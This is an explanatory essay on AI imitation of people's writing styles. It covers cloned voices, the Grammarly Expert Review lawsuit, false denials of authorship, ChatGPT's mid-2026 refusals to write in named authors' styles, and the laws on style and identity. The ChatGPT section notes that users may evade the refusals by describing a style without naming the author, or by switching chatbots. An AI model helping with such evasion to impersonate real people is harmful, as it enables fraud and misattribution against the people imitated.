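Cloned voices seem to be more convincing than imitated writing. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that people thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. Most written imitations produced by prompting a language model do far worse on authorship tests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people judged the voices and software classified the writing. But a few seconds of speech carry much more information about who is speaking than a few typed words do about who wrote them.

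Style probably matters more in a long correspondence. A single odd message is easy to excuse, but a mother who gets ten odd emails from her daughter may call her to check. Reported cases can't show how much style matters, because attempts that nobody noticed don't get reported. With the managers' permission, a company could measure the effect of style in a phishing drill. It would send employees the same request from the same account, half in their manager's style and half in a chatbot's default style, and compare the responses.

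### Words credited to people who never said them

An imitation can harm someone even if it is labelled as AI. In 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying users machine-written feedback "inspired" by real people. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* names Stephen King and Steven Pinker among them, along with lesser-known academics, some of whom are dead. The company doesn't appear to have asked anyone for permission.

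The journalist Julia Angwin learned from another reporter's work that Grammarly's tool used her name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). In March 2026, she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company misused the identities of hundreds of journalists, authors, writers and editors for profit. Grammarly has withdrawn the tool.

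This complaint depends little on whether the feedback resembled anything Angwin would say. Bad advice could damage her reputation as an editor, and good advice could compete with work she is paid for. High persona fidelity would make the second harm worse.

Digital twins raise the same problem when someone presents a twin's answers as the real person's views. A company might ask an employee's twin whether the employee would accept a transfer, or a campaign might publish a simulated voter's answers as opinions. Twins are unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, so the person could easily be blamed for an opinion they don't hold. A twin built from someone's long survey record may look especially authoritative.

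Gupta and Ishihara also describe a more deliberate version, in which someone publishes disinformation in a target's style so that the public blames the target. A correction may not undo the damage, since it may never reach the people who saw the false statement.

Models that recognise authors or piece together facts about them can also link anonymous accounts to their owners with little effort. The owner loses their anonymity, and an impersonator who makes the link gets more samples of the owner's writing.

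### Disowning genuine writing

As imitations improve, it becomes easier for people to deny words they really wrote. Legal scholars call the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend. In a 2024 study, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, who read how a politician might respond to reports of a real scandal. Falsely claiming that the story was misinformation increased support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. The false claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

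Those were news reports, not the politicians' own emails, so the study doesn't test this kind of denial directly. Still, a false denial seems most likely to work against written evidence. Unlike a video, which shows the person's face and surroundings, a screenshot of an email shows only words that anyone could have typed.

Authorship verification can help test the excuse that a chatbot wrote something. Suppose that 90% of a person's genuine texts pass a verification test (an invented number). If 2.5% of imitations pass, as with Claude Opus 4.5 in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, the likelihood ratio for a text that passes is

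0.90 / 0.025 = 36

The result is then 36 times as likely if the person wrote the text as it would be if Claude had imitated them. With Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate of 32.5%, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.325 ≈ 2.8, which is weak evidence. So the excuse becomes harder to disprove as models improve.

*The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* describes experiments in which students acting as jurors tended to treat weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence. A linguist who reports a ratio of 2.8 could therefore make a jury more likely to believe the denial.

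Some denials of authorship are only partly true. The same work distinguishes between supplying the earlier material, choosing the words, revising them and signing the result. If a minister signs a letter that a chatbot drafted, a style test may correctly show that the minister didn't choose the words, but the minister still approved them. A record of who sent or approved the letter would be better evidence of responsibility than its style.

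### ChatGPT's refusals to copy named authors

In July 2026, ChatGPT began refusing to write in the styles of many famous authors. On 15 July, the research outlet No Latency published a comparison of five chatbots based on 35 responses. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports that ChatGPT at that time refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July, the technology site Ars Technica found that it also avoided requests to imitate Ernest Hemingway and Charles Dickens.

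When ChatGPT refuses to imitate an author, it usually offers a substitute. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that when someone asked for an imitation of John Steinbeck, ChatGPT wrote a 750-word story about the Depression based on what it called broader qualities, such as economic hardship and vivid rural landscapes. Users may be able to avoid the refusal by describing an author's style without naming the author.

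It isn't clear what rule ChatGPT follows. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) describes a test in which it refused to imitate Agatha Christie because her works were "still under copyright". The Next Web concludes that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has restricted imitation of authors whose work is still in copyright. But that rule wouldn't cover Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels have been out of copyright for generations. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to write in Stephen King's style but agreed to write as Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe.

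The chatbot may apply its rule inconsistently, or OpenAI may have been changing the rule while people were testing it. ChatGPT's explanation for a refusal is also poor evidence of company policy, just as chatbots' explanations for naming Piper were poor evidence of how they recognised her. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of the previous December, didn't mention imitating writers' styles, and the company didn't answer Ars Technica's questions.

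In No Latency's comparison, Perplexity, like ChatGPT, refused to imitate living authors. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot agreed but added caveats, and Google's Gemini agreed without any. If ChatGPT refuses, a user can therefore switch to another chatbot.

All these tests used the names of famous authors. They don't show whether ChatGPT would refuse a user who pastes in three emails from a manager and asks for a fourth. A rule against such requests would be hard to write, because the user might be the manager. So the refusals protect novelists from pastiche but may do nothing to protect the private people whom fraudsters are most likely to impersonate.

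### What the law covers

US copyright protects particular wording but not a general style. A story in King's style is normally lawful unless it becomes "substantially similar" to something he wrote. The large copyright cases against AI companies mostly concern books the companies copied for training. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, for example, was about pirated copies of books, not chatbots that write like them.

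Authors could still challenge imitations indirectly, by objecting to the use of their books in training. US courts consider several factors when deciding whether copying without permission is fair use, including its effect on the market for the original. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to produce similar writing is harder to justify as fair use if readers might buy the result instead. That argument has some force, because readers preferred such imitations to trained writers' work. But it concerns copying the books, so it wouldn't help an author whose style a model can imitate from a lawful description.

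The other relevant laws mostly protect a person's identity or require disclosure.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Does it protect written style? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | In force | Particular wording | No, unless the text is too similar to an existing work |
| Right of publicity, under US state laws | In force in many states | Commercial use of someone's identity, such as their name, likeness or voice | Probably only if the text also uses the person's name or another sign of identity |
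| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including simulated voices | No |
| NO FAKES Act | A bill in the US Congress | Realistic digital copies of someone's voice or appearance | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from August 2026 | Labelling of AI-generated content and deepfakes | No, but some labelling duties cover text |

Angwin's case belongs to the second row. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that the right of publicity concerns the use of someone's identity, whether or not anyone copied their work. Grammarly advertised its experts by name, which makes the claim much easier to bring than one about style alone. In 1988, a US appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement that used a sound-alike. A writer with a very recognisable style could try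 a similar argument, but that ruling was about a singing voice.

Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act with singers in mind. It defines a voice as a sound that people can identify with a particular person, a definition that excludes writing. The law also covers tools whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. A chatbot that could only write as one named columnist wouldn't fall under that provision, although using the columnist's name to sell it might break another part of the law.

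The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It would cover realistic replicas in recordings and images, so it is aimed at fakes like the Rubio impersonator's voicemails but not the text messages.

The EU AI Act's rules on text are meant to reveal that a machine produced it. Companies that provide text generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, although in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027 to comply. People who use AI professionally to publish text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images,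 audio and video but not writing. A private email in somebody else's style therefore needs no visible label, and a fraudster would ignore a labelling rule even if one applied.

Tricking someone into sending money is still a crime, whether or not the message imitates a relative. The gap in the law concerns imitations that aren't used to steal anything, such as an invented interview on a website with no advertising.

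### The cases for permitting and restricting imitation

The first argument for permitting imitation is that it is common and useful. Writers learn by copying other writers, and a parody works only if readers recognise its target. Scholars use pastiche to study what makes an author distinctive, and testing authorship software requires imitations. If the law protected styles, the first successful author in a genre might be able to stop later authors from writing in it.

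Many people also want a model to imitate them. Someone who writes fifty emails a day may prefer drafts that sound like their own, and a person who can no longer type easily may need them. A ban on imitating real people would prevent this unless users could prove who they were. The same techniques can hide a writer's style, which helps people who would be in danger if identified. Some people defend even deceptive imitation in certain settings, such as undercover police work, where officers sometimes take over a real person's online account and have to write like that person.

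The strongest arguments for restricting imitation concern its scale and the author's consent. Leaving style unprotected did little harm when a good imitation took a skilled writer many hours. Robert Brauneis, a law professor quoted by The Next Web, says that personal style could never before be imitated "as well and as inexpensively" as it can be now. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, advises its members not to use AI to mimic other authors' distinctive styles. Dead authors can't object to being imitated, and living authors can object but can't easily compete with imitations that cost almost nothing.

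Rules against copying a style are a poor way to prevent deception. A fraudster could get around them by describing the style instead of naming the person, or by downloading a model with no such rule, and they would stop honest parodists who name their target. A rule against falsely presenting words as someone else's would target the harm more precisely. It would cover the Rubio impersonation and an invented interview, but allow labelled parody and a model that drafts its user's own emails. It might not cover Grammarly's tool, which described its feedback as "inspired" by the experts, so using people's names to sell a product would need a separate rule about consent.

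Neither rule would address competition. A publisher could sell a machine-written novel openly advertised as an imitation of a living author, and nobody would be deceived about who wrote it. If readers bought it instead of the author's next book, the author would still lose income. A more accurate authorship test wouldn't settle whether that loss should count against an imitation, because that is a question about how society pays writers.
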